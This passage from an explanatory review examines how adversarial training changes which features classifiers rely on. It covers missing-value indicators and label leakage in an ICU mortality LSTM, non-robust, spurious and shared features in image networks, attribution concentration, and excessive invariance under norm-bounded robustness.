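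The residual transformation supports the result for the indicators. A correlation of −0.59 means that altered indicators tend to be low where the originals were high, yet the predictions hardly change. After adversarial training, the search could push the indicators even further towards the opposite of their original values.

The gating scores suggest that the adversarially trained network depends more on the missing-value indicators than the ordinary network does, but the residual correlations suggest that it depends on them less. One possible reason for the disagreement is that the residual transformation can change several features together so that their effects cancel, whereas gating can only rescale each feature separately. The experiment therefore doesn't firmly support the idea that the network shifted its reliance from the indicators to the patients' physiology.

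The indicators' mean score was already only 0.0485 in the ordinary network. Summed over all 17 indicators, the scores fell from about 0.82 to 0.20 with adversarial training. Many indicators could each have lost a little, or one could have lost a lot, and we can't tell which from the averages.

Some individual scores make clinical sense. Height scored low in the ordinary network, and so did the capillary refill rate, a test of how fast colour returns to pressed skin, which was available at only 0.28% of time steps. The total coma score also scored low, which Bahadori and Price attribute to the network being able to get the same information from the separate eye, motor and verbal scores. It scored even lower after adversarial training. Mean blood pressure scored lower than the systolic and diastolic pressures, from which doctors can estimate it. Because the total coma score and mean blood pressure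 overlap with other inputs, their low scores are weak evidence of how important they are for a patient.

### The oxygen-saturation indicator

In the ordinary network, the indicator for a missing oxygen saturation reading was, in Bahadori and Price's words, "exceptionally important". They note that without this reading, staff may not know whether a patient is getting enough oxygen. In the revised version of their paper, they also raise the possibility of label leakage, which occurs when the inputs contain information that is available only because the outcome has happened or is about to happen.

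The worry arises because the benchmark leaves no gap between the 48 hours of input and the outcome, as Wang, McDermott and colleagues (2019) point out in *MIMIC-Extract*. If a patient dies at hour 48.5, the record probably contains signs of the final decline, such as last-minute aggressive treatment, so the model predicts something the staff already know. Their own mortality tasks use the first 24 hours of data and include only patients with at least 30 hours, which leaves a six-hour gap.

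A missing oxygen reading could be a sign of this kind, for example if staff disconnect a monitor because they are withdrawing care. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model predicts death at the moment staff disconnect a ventilator after the family decided to end treatment. Bahadori and Price did not test whether this explains their result, and an early gap in monitoring might reflect something else.

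A separate analysis of timing is consistent with leakage but doesn't establish it. Bahadori and Price split each record into four periods and computed scores for each. The ordinary LSTM depended more on recent information, particularly in the measurements. This could be because signs of imminent death were leaking in, because a patient's latest condition is the best guide to what happens next, or because LSTMs favour recent inputs. A transformer gave equal weight to the measurements from all four periods, which suggests that the LSTM's architecture is at least part of the reason. When Bahadori and Price split the records into trends instead, the average level and the linear trend mattered most to both networks.

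Researchers still disagree about what counts as leakage-safe. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) treats a 48-hour window as its main leakage-safe test for intensive care. The window excludes comfort-care orders from the end of a long stay, but it can still include them for a patient who dies at hour 48.5. Leakage can also be more obvious. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its mortality model used each patient's total length of stay as an input, which isn't known until the stay ends.

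If the oxygen indicator does leak the outcome, ignoring it would lower the model's AUROC slightly, but the score would better reflect how well the model would predict in a hospital. The drop would not make the model less useful there.

### Did the network stop using missingness?

Even if the network no longer uses the indicator inputs, it may still detect which measurements are missing from the zeros used to fill the gaps. In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) trained LSTMs to recognise 128 diagnoses in children in intensive care. Without any indicators, an LSTM did slightly better when they filled gaps with zeros than when they carried the last measurement forward (an AUROC of 0.8662 against 0.8600, pooled over all diagnoses). Logistic regression and a simpler neural network showed the opposite pattern. Lipton and colleagues suspect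 that the LSTM had learned to recognise a zero as a missing value, and they warn that it may be impossible to completely prevent a sufficiently powerful model from detecting missingness.

Lipton and colleagues' filled-in zeros were easier to spot than Bahadori and Price's, because Lipton and colleagues scaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1, which put zero at the very bottom of the range. Bahadori and Price followed the preprocessing in *Temporal-Clustering Invariance in Irregular Healthcare Time Series* (Bahadori and Lipton, 2020), which shifts each measurement so that its average is zero. A single filled-in zero then looks like a real reading near the average, and a network could tell the two apart only by responding sharply to values at exactly zero. Adversarial training should discourage such a sharp response, since a tiny change to the input would trigger or suppress it.

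A long run of zeros, however, probably means that nobody recorded the patient's heart rate, because heart rate seldom stays almost exactly at the average for many hours. Small changes to each value would not hide such a run. An adversarially trained LSTM could therefore stop using the indicator for heart rate and still respond to the absence of heart-rate readings. MIND does not show whether this happened, because it scores the indicator and the measurement as separate inputs.

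The fixed Wasserstein distance could also lower the indicators' scores after adversarial training, even if the network still used all its inputs in the same proportions. Suppose adversarial training made the predictions less extreme, so that two patients with predicted risks of 10% and 50% now get 20% and 40%. The ranking, and so the AUROC, stays the same. But an average shift of 5 percentage points is now twice as large relative to the spread of the predictions, so the search can remove more of the data before it reaches the limit, which could lower the indicators' scores. This could explain the residual results, where both correlations went down, but it can't easily explain the gating results, where the measurements' scores went up. Setting the limit relative to the spread of each network's predictions would remove the problem.

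All 24 runs used the same two LSTMs and repeated only the search for a transformation. Two networks with different random starting weights can divide their reliance differently among redundant inputs even after identical training, so some of the difference between these two may have nothing to do with adversarial training. The drop of 0.0046 in AUROC is also hard to interpret. Bahadori and Lipton give the benchmark's test set as 3,236 patients, which is probably too few to distinguish two models with such close scores.

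The MIND scores also have no independent check. They agreed with averaged saliency on one clinical network but not on another. This mixed result can't validate MIND, but it doesn't mean that MIND is wrong either, because saliency measures something different.

The mechanism is unclear too. Bahadori and Price don't report the perturbation budget, the norm, the number of PGD steps or whether they rescaled the indicators. Their preprocessing came from Bahadori and Lipton, whose inputs had no indicators, so the earlier paper doesn't show how the indicators were scaled. In a linear model, scaling alone can determine whether ℓ∞ adversarial training eliminates an indicator. The result could therefore reflect a general tendency of adversarial training or only the way the indicators were coded. Bahadori and Price also trained the transformer adversarially, and its AUROC barely fell (0.8539 to 0.8533),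 but they used it to study timing and reported the main comparison only for the LSTM. No one appears to have published a replication on another dataset.

A more direct and fairly easy test would be to train several LSTMs with adversarial training and several without, shuffle the indicators among test patients while leaving the measurements alone, and compare how far the predictions move. Shuffling related indicators together would account for redundancy between them. Repeating the test with 0/1 and standardised indicators, at several perturbation budgets, would show whether the indicators' scale explains the effect. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to conclude that one adversarially trained LSTM depended less on its indicator inputs than one ordinary LSTM did, but not that it ignored missingness.

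### Should a clinical model use missingness at all?

Lipton and colleagues make a good case that a clinical model should use missing-value indicators. Their data covered 10,401 stays and 13 measurements. An LSTM given only the indicators reached a pooled AUROC of 0.8409. The baseline for this measure is 0.7128, not 0.5, because that is the score from predicting each diagnosis at its overall frequency. Zero-filled measurements alone gave 0.8662, and adding the indicators raised this to 0.8730, the best result of any model they tested. For some diagnoses, the indicators alone did better than the measurements. The AUROC for end-stage kidney disease was 0.9043 with only the indicators and 0.8548 with only the measurements, though few patients had any one diagnosis, so the individual figures are noisy.

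Networks can also use indicators more flexibly than linear models. In a linear model, an indicator has the same effect as replacing the missing measurement with one fixed number, whatever else is known about the patient. But as Lipton and colleagues point out, a missing heart rate might mean that a patient is having an emergency or has gone for a walk down the corridor. A recurrent network can use the rest of the record to distinguish these cases. Consistent with this, adding indicators to zero-filled data helped the LSTM about twice as much as it helped logistic regression (0.0068 against 0.0035).

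The argument against relying on these patterns is that they reflect what doctors do, which a model may change. Lipton and colleagues cite a pneumonia model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death for patients who also had asthma. These patients did better because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment would have withheld it from patients whose lives it was saving. Similarly, if a model learns from missing-value indicators that patients without a certain test are usually healthy, doctors who rely on its low risk estimates when deciding whom to test may skip the test for patients who need it.

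Recording habits can also differ for reasons that have little to do with health. Bahadori and Lipton describe a patient who has several procedures in one hospital visit, but who would have had some of them later and elsewhere if they had gone to a smaller clinic. Insurance rules and the time of admission can have similar effects. Bahadori and Lipton argue that a model should be robust to such differences but still keep some information about timing, because frequent visits often indicate severe illness. Their training method therefore merges neighbouring entries at random and keeps a count of how many it has merged.

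Their experiments also give a rough idea of how much cruder methods reduce performance. In one comparison, they randomly deleted measurements and cut off the early part of patients' records during training, and the AUROC for mortality fell from 0.8642 to 0.8527. Random deletion makes a missing value less informative, because the value may have been deleted by chance. But some of the drop may come from the shortened records, and the model had no explicit missing-value indicators, so the figure is only suggestive.

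Whether a model should stop using missing-value indicators therefore depends on whether the hospital's testing habits will last. If the model stays on the same wards with the same record software, dropping the indicators probably makes its predictions worse. Dropping them could help, as it would have in Groenwold's simulation, if the hospital is about to start testing every patient routinely or send the model elsewhere.

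Adversarial training cannot distinguish these situations. PGD makes only small changes, whereas a new testing policy switches many indicators from 1 to 0 at once and replaces the filled-in zeros with real measurements. Training against small changes may make a network depend less on its indicators, whether or not the information in them will last. An engineer who wants to protect a model against a change in testing habits would do better to simulate that change and measure how the predictions change.

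## Which image features do adversarially trained classifiers gain and lose?

Much of the evidence on how adversarial training changes which features a network relies on comes from image classifiers, because photographs are far easier to edit than patient records. Researchers can, for example, replace the lake behind a bird with a forest and count how many predictions change. A feature here is usually a pattern that the network computes from many pixels, such as the outline of an ear or the colour of the background, because a single pixel means little by itself.

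### Predictive features that small changes can reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues claim that ordinary networks are easy to fool because they use patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the image. On this account, adversarial training makes a network robust by stopping it from using such patterns.

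Their definitions cover two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the images and on the norm and budget that people choose.

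To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another one.
3. Alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class.
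5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The 43.7% result is the most convincing, even though it is the lowest. Suppose the rule relabels every dog as a cat. The visible features of a dog then predict "cat" throughout the training set, and a network that learned them would label dogs in the test set as cats. To classify a test image correctly, the network must use the faint patterns that the alterations introduced instead of the features a person would see. With random targets, the alterations might also make the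 robust features slightly predictive of the new label. Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Goh, who found that this leakage could account for a small amount of accuracy.

These patterns seem to belong to the data rather than to one network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with rule-based targets, which they had altered to fool a ResNet-50, a common image network. Attacks designed for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these images.

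The relabelling experiment concerns ordinary training. To study adversarial training, Ilyas and colleagues built a different dataset. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. The new images should contain the features that this network uses and little else that predicts the label. Ordinary training on them produced a classifier with good accuracy on both unaltered and attacked test images. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the source, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The adversarially trained network apparently does not use much of what makes ordinary networks fragile. The method assumes that matching one set of features leaves all the others uninformative, which nobody can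 check directly.

"Removes" may still be too strong a word. Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget. In this model, adversarial training estimates the class averages correctly but overestimates the variances. For uncorrelated features, the estimated variance is

$$\sigma_r^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \tfrac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

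where 1/λ starts at zero and grows with the budget. Each feature's weight is its class average divided by this variance. Take a coarse feature with average 1 and variance 1, and a fine one with average 0.2 and variance 0.01. The fine feature is the better predictor, because its average is two standard deviations from zero instead of one. Ordinary training gives the two features weights of 1 and 20. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weights become 0.84 and 1.46. The classifier still uses the fine feature, but much less than before. This fits the dual-norm rule, under which an ℓ2 budget shrinks small weights without eliminating them.

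Adversarial training may also fail to settle on any set of features. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, treat it as a game in which the classifier and the adversary take turns making their best response to each other. They prove that, although the game has a unique equilibrium with a robust classifier, this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier with robust and non-robust features. For example, suppose a feature averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, and the adversary can shift it by up to 0.3. The adversary moves the first average to −0.2, so the classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The adversary then moves that average to 0.4, and the classifier switches back to a positive weight. Balcan and colleagues also observed non-convergence in experiments.

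Not all successful attacks work through non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for altered images that exploit a flaw specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and cite examples Nakkiran constructed, from which a new network can't learn anything that generalises. A network that becomes more robust has therefore not necessarily dropped a predictive feature, since training may only have fixed such a flaw.

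### Shape, texture and shared parts

Many people would describe the effect of adversarial training as a shift from texture (fine surface patterns, such as fur) to shape (the outline of the object). Moayeri and colleagues cite a study by Geirhos and colleagues, which found that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are biased towards texture, and that a stronger bias towards shape improves robustness.

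One plausible reason to expect this effect is that an adversary can erase low-contrast features more easily than high-contrast ones. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the ℓ∞ budget is 8, the adversary can change each value by at most 8. That is enough to erase a texture whose light and dark parts differ by 10, but it does little to the outline of a dark bird against a bright sky, where the values may differ by 150. However, high contrast is not unique to shapes. A zebra's stripes are a texture and would survive the attack, while the outline of a white rabbit on snow might not. The argument also gives no reason for a classifier to prefer the outline of the object to a high-contrast pattern behind it.

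Recent work suggests that the features a classifier uses also change during adversarial training. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) study cross-class features, which several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They call all other features class-specific. To measure how much a network uses cross-class features, they run it on attacked images and multiply each activation in the last hidden layer by its weight for the image's own class. They average these products over the images in each class, then compute the cosine similarity between the averages for every pair of classes. The network's score is the sum of the positive similarities, with each pair counted twice, so the maximum for ten classes is 90.

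A ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) with three ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives the score, followed by the accuracy on attacked test images. "Best" is the point in training when that accuracy peaked.

| Budget (of 255) | Epoch 10 | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 25.6 (47.8%) | 9.0 (42.5%) |
| 12 | 15.6 (29.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 8.7 (34.1%) |
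| 16 | 14.4 (23.8%) | 17.5 (31.3%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

In each case the network first gained shared features, then lost most of them as its robustness on new images fell. Wei and colleagues found the same decline between the best point in training and the end on two other datasets, under ℓ2 training, and in a vision transformer. They found no significant decline with a perturbation budget of only 2.

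One explanation for the loss of features that classes share is how training images are labelled. A wheel raises the score for "truck" as well as for "car", but a car photograph is labelled only "car". Once the training loss is low, the easiest way to reduce it further is to rely on parts that only cars have.

A small theoretical model makes this precise. It has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. Every feature that is present has average μ and standard deviation σ. To tell class 1 from class 2, the network can use class 1's own feature and the one that class 1 shares with class 3. The loss counts only the closest wrong class, so an image benefits only from the weaker of its two shared features, which averages μ − σ/√π. An ℓ∞ attack reduces the advantage from any feature by 2ε, because it can lower that feature and raise the rival's. Training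 therefore keeps a class's own feature whenever ε is below μ/2, but it drops the shared features once ε exceeds

$$\varepsilon_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)$$

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and about 0.36. Between these limits, training discards features that would have helped. Wei and colleagues prove that increasing the weight on the shared features, up to the weight on the class's own feature, always raises the chance of a correct answer under attack.

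Heat maps of the networks' attention don't entirely fit the idea of a shift to shape. Wei and colleagues looked at images that the network classified correctly under attack at its best point in training but not at the end. For one car, the network responded to the whole vehicle, including the wheels, at its best point, but only to the roof at the end. In other images, the final network responded mainly to a horse's mane, a frog's eyes or a bird's feathers. These are local details, and some of them are textures. However, the images were chosen because the final network misclassified them under attack, so they may not be typical.

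The comparison between adversarial and ordinary training is less clear. Wei and colleagues report much lower scores for ordinary networks, but they computed those scores on unaltered images because ordinary networks have almost no accuracy under attack. The difference could therefore come partly from the images. The decline within adversarial training doesn't have this problem. Because of that decline, two studies of "the" adversarially trained network could reach different conclusions simply because one stopped training earlier. It is harder to say whether losing shared features causes the fall in robustness, since both happen late in training.

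### Why a robust network might rely on the background

Ilyas and colleagues sort features by how easily a small change can reverse them. Moayeri and colleagues sort them by whether they determine the label (core) or are only correlated with it in the training data (spurious). A spurious feature can be hard to reverse. If most photographs of cows show green fields, the field is spurious, but a small change to the pixels won't make it look like a beach. Adversarial training could therefore make the network stop using fragile patterns and rely more on the field.

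In the linear regression of Moayeri and colleagues, the features and the noise follow Gaussian distributions, so the worst-case loss has a simple form:

$$L(\theta) = \Big(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2 + \Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2$$

Here σ_θ² is the average squared error without an attack, and ‖θ‖q is the dual norm of the weights. A model with a larger σ_θ² can still have a lower error under attack if its dual norm is small enough.

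Suppose the outcome equals a core feature x₁ plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, and a spurious feature x₂ is a copy of x₁ with extra noise of standard deviation 0.2. One model puts a weight of 1 on x₁. Another puts 0.5 on each. With ε = 0.5, their losses are:

| Adversary | Core feature only | Half on each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| ℓ1 | 0.340 | 0.139 |
| ℓ2 | 0.340 | 0.225 |
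| ℓ∞ | 0.340 | 0.383 |
| ℓ∞, spurious feature multiplied by 3 | 0.340 | 0.206 |

Without an attack, the spurious feature only adds noise. Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget, using it helps because spreading the weight across features makes the model harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a game between the model and an adversary. If the model uses only core features, the adversary puts its whole budget into perturbing them, and using the untouched spurious features then helps the model. The reverse happens if the model uses only spurious features, so in equilibrium it uses both.

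Under an ℓ∞ budget, spreading the weight does not protect the model, but tripling the scale of the spurious feature helps. The model then needs only a third of the weight to get the same information, so a change of 0.5 has a third of the effect.

If the correlation breaks, so that x₂ keeps its spread but is no longer related to x₁, the mixed model's squared error on unattacked data rises from 0.02 to 0.52, while the core-only model's stays at 0.01. Moayeri and colleagues simulated a milder version of this shift by adding random noise to the relationship between the spurious features and the rest. For the ℓ∞ case, they first multiplied the spurious features by 3. Models that could use all the features were consistently more vulnerable to the shift than models restricted to the core ones.

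### Tests on ImageNet networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, with five budgets for each combination of architecture (ResNet-18 or ResNet-50) and norm (ℓ2 or ℓ∞). They compared these with an ordinary network of each architecture.

The most direct test used ImageNet-9, in which researchers cut objects out of photographs and paste them onto new backgrounds. The new background comes from another picture of the same class in one version and from a random picture in the other. The difference in accuracy between the two versions, called the background gap, measures how much accuracy a network loses when the background no longer matches the object. Both versions involve pasting, so the artificial look of the images should contribute little to the gap.

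Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger gap than the baseline, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 with a budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The ℓ2 results are fairly strong evidence that ℓ2 training widens the gap, although the ten networks aren't independent tests because they are variations on two architectures. Five out of ten is what one would expect if ℓ∞ training had no consistent effect.

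Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto scenes, gave a similar result. In 95% of its training images, the background matches the bird, with land birds on land and water birds on water. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's features fixed, trained only a new final layer on these images, and compared accuracy on birds in the usual and the unusual setting. The accuracy gap was larger than the baseline's for all the ℓ2-trained networks and for 60% of the ℓ∞-trained ones. This method shows which features were easy for the final layer to use, so a network whose features describe birds poorly would do badly even if adversarial training had taught it nothing new about backgrounds.

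A third approach adds noise to either the object or the background and compares how much accuracy drops. If noise on the object hurts accuracy more, the network is relatively sensitive to the object. This requires knowing where the object is, so *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022) introduced RIVAL10, a dataset of 26,000 images in ten classes with an outline of every object. On RIVAL10, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training reduced relative sensitivity to the object. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only ℓ2 training reduced it.

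Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the scale of the spurious features explains the difference. Making one class's background look like another's takes a large change when there are only ten very different classes. Among 1,000 classes, many backgrounds are similar, so a small change is enough and the background offers less protection. This explanation fits their linear result, but they did not measure the scale of the backgrounds in either dataset. Unlike the other test, the RIVAL10 test also required extra training on the ten classes.

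Moayeri and colleagues also tested the networks on two sets of harder images. ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur and noise to the whole picture but leaves the link between object and background intact. ObjectNet, which consists of photos people took of household objects in their own homes, breaks that link. Since adversarially trained networks are less accurate to begin with, they divided each network's accuracy on the harder images by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was roughly constant for ImageNet-C, but for ObjectNet it was lower in the adversarially trained networks.

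They conclude that reliance on spurious features causes the extra loss. The contrast supports this, but ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the viewpoint, which may have caused the loss instead. A less accurate network might also have a lower ratio on ObjectNet regardless of how it was trained. Ordinary networks with equally low ImageNet accuracy would have made a better comparison.

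In a final experiment, Moayeri and colleagues planted a spurious feature. They gave most CIFAR-10 images from five classes a slight red tint and most from the other five a slight green tint, and reversed the tints for a minority. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate on test images that kept the link, and their advantage was up to four times as large under attack as without one. A faint tint across the whole picture can make a network harder to fool, which contradicts the common view that spurious features make networks vulnerable. Moayeri and colleagues call the example contrived, and the advantage depends on test images that keep the link between tint and class.

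These findings show that robust features are not always relevant. They don't refute Ilyas and colleagues, because the fragile patterns they describe are probably different from backgrounds and tints.

### When ℓ∞ training reduces reliance on spurious features

The mixed results for ℓ∞ training may have a systematic explanation. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find that ℓ∞ perturbations can make a classifier rely less on a spurious feature. Whether they do depends on how often the spurious feature agrees with the label in the training data and on each feature's separability, meaning how far apart its two clusters are relative to their spread.

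Their analysis starts with the best linear classifier on unaltered data. Suppose the core and spurious features are equally separable, with each cluster centred one standard deviation from zero. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of cases, their formulas give it 0.76 times the core feature's weight. The classifier is right about 92% of the time when the two features agree and 58% of the time when they conflict. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in only 70% of cases, its relative weight falls to 0.21, and the accuracies become 88% and 78%.

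Full adversarial training is hard to analyse, so Wang and colleagues simplify it. They train one classifier on unaltered data, use it to alter every training example once, and train a second classifier on the altered examples. This amounts to one round of the game that Balcan and colleagues describe. They then compare the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature is uninformative.

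ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy for a wide range of separabilities when the bias in the training data was moderate, but when it was severe they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious feature. ℓ2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement. Both kinds of perturbation could make the classifier worse when the bias was severe and the spurious feature was easier to separate.

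A rough calculation with average strengths reproduces this pattern. Suppose the core and spurious features are both centred at ±1. The core feature has a strength of 1, while a spurious feature that agrees with the label in 70% of cases has an average strength of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from each, which is 25% of the spurious feature's strength but only 10% of the core feature's. At 95% agreement, the spurious strength is 0.9 and both features lose about the same share. If the spurious feature is also easier to separate, with clusters at ±2, its strength is 1.8 and the core feature loses the larger share. An ℓ2 attack instead concentrates on whichever feature has the larger weight, which is usually the core feature when bias is moderate.

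All of this evidence comes from synthetic data. Wang and colleagues used linear classifiers on Gaussian data with two features, and their theoretical comparison used a perturbation budget of 0.01, which is tiny next to clusters centred between 0.5 and 3. The pattern held when they repeated the experiments with adversarial training that recomputes the attack at every step. But they leave real data to future work, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a background is from an object in photographs. Their result makes it plausible that the ℓ∞-trained ImageNet networks split evenly because the conditions differed, but it doesn't confirm this.

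### A few pixels dominate

Adversarial training also affects how evenly a network relies on different parts of an image. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inequality Phenomenon in $l_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats*, found that a few features dominate the predictions of ℓ∞-trained networks, and more so as the perturbation budget grows. Chalasani and colleagues had presented much the same concentration as an advantage because it makes explanations shorter. Duan and colleagues regard it as a weakness, and showed that adding noise to the few important features or covering them up easily fools such a network.

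Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in $L_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, repeated the comparison with a ResNet-18 and measured how concentrated the attribution was with the Gini index. The index is 0 if every pixel has the same attribution and close to 1 if a single pixel has all of it. If a fraction p of the pixels shared all the attribution equally, the index would be 1 − p.

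| Dataset | Gini index, ordinary training | Gini index, ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.530 | 0.666 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.544 | 0.933 |

On ImageNet-100, this is like going from 46% of the pixels sharing all the attribution to 7%. The attributions are gradients, so the index describes the network's sensitivity to pixels, not its reliance on them. The gradients also shrank to about 2% of their original total, so an important pixel in the adversarially trained network is important only relative to the other pixels.

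Adding noise to pixels or covering them comes closer to measuring reliance. On ImageNet-100, the adversarially trained network made more errors than the ordinary one when Chen and colleagues covered the regions around its most important pixels. It was also more vulnerable to strong noise on randomly chosen pixels, so its weakness wasn't limited to the most important ones. But on CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained network coped better than the ordinary one with both targeted noise and occlusion, even though its attributions were more concentrated. As Chen and colleagues point out, a higher index doesn't necessarily mean that a network is more vulnerable to targeted noise.

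Chen and colleagues also reduced the concentration directly by rewarding the network, during adversarial training, for having gradients that point in the same direction as an ordinary network's. With the strongest reward, the index on ImageNet-100 fell from 0.933 to 0.694, while accuracy under adversarial attack fell only from 33.3% to 31.2%, so most of the concentration was unnecessary for robustness. Across the settings they tried, the error rate under targeted noise dropped from around 70% to as low as around 10%. The important pixels still clustered in a few regions, such as a bird's wings, but the network depended on more of them within each region.

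## Can robustness to small changes make a model ignore changes that matter?

Adversarial training keeps each image's original label, so if an alteration turns a 3 into a 5, the network learns to call that 5 a 3. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argued that this danger is real and that networks trained to resist small changes also ignore some changes that matter. The same five researchers added a theory and more experiments in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Bahadori and Price linked their clinical result to a similar argument.

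### Two kinds of adversarial example

Both papers judge a classifier against an oracle O, which gives the correct label for any input. In practice, the oracle is a group of people looking at the image. It can also answer ⊥, which means that the image shows no recognisable digit. Suppose a classifier f labels an image x correctly, and x* is an altered version within distance ε of x. Tramèr and colleagues define two ways in which x* can expose a fault:

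- x* is a *sensitivity-based adversarial example* if f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label, so a new prediction must be wrong.
- x* is an *invariance-based adversarial example* if f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥. People now see a different digit, but the prediction is the same as before.

PGD searches for sensitivity-based examples, in which a small change to the input changes the model's label but not the correct one. A classifier that gives every image the same label has no such examples, but its label also stays the same when the digit changes. The distance limit also matters for invariance-based examples, in which the correct label changes but the model's does not. Without it, an attacker could start from an 8 and present any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8, which would only be an ordinary error.

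Ignoring a few input coordinates can cause both faults. Jacobsen and colleagues show this with a synthetic task in which a classifier must identify whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The classifier computes the point's length from only 490 of the coordinates. The other 10 typically hold only 2% of the squared length, so it is almost always right on random points.

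An adversary can take a point on the inner sphere and increase only the 10 missing coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The correct answer changes, but the classifier still computes the same length. A typical point has to move about 0.7. On the outer sphere, the adversary can shrink the coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarge the other 10, keeping the total length at 1.3. This changes the prediction but not the correct answer. Neither attack works on the other sphere, so someone who tested only for sensitivity would find no fault with the classifier on the inner sphere.

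### Why no single budget fits

The argument that adversarial training causes excessive invariance has four steps:

1. Training with a budget ε asks the network to give the original label to every input within ε of a training image.
2. Each image x with label y has a nearest change that turns it into something else. Its size is

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

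3. Under the usual norms, some changes larger than ε*(x) leave the correct label the same.
4. If ε is at most ε*(x), training around x doesn't cover these larger harmless changes, and they may still fool the network. If ε is greater than ε*(x), the allowed region contains a real change of label, and a network that meets the training objective there has to ignore it.

The third step is easy to confirm on MNIST. Most pixels are close to 0 or 1, so moving a digit one pixel to the right changes some pixels by nearly 1. The ℓ∞ distance is therefore almost as large as it can be, even though the digit is the same. Yet a budget of 0.4 per pixel, which is too small to include this shift, allows changes that turn many digits into other digits.

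The ℓ2 norm has the same problem with photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues made two changes to a picture of a tennis ball and a strawberry. A barely visible change had an ℓ2 size of 24.3, while one that removed the ball had a size of only 23.2. They concede that the picture is ambiguous because it contains two objects.

The fourth step is weaker for small budgets than for large ones. A harmless change may take an image far from the original but close to another training image. For example, if the training data include a similar 3 slightly further to the right, training around that image may cover the shift. Other training images can't solve the problem for a large budget, because the network has to give the wrong answer wherever it satisfies the objective.

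A classifier can avoid both faults, as the oracle does. But wherever ε exceeds ε*(x), adversarial training penalizes a classifier for giving the oracle's answer to the altered image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so using one budget for all images makes this problem harder to avoid.

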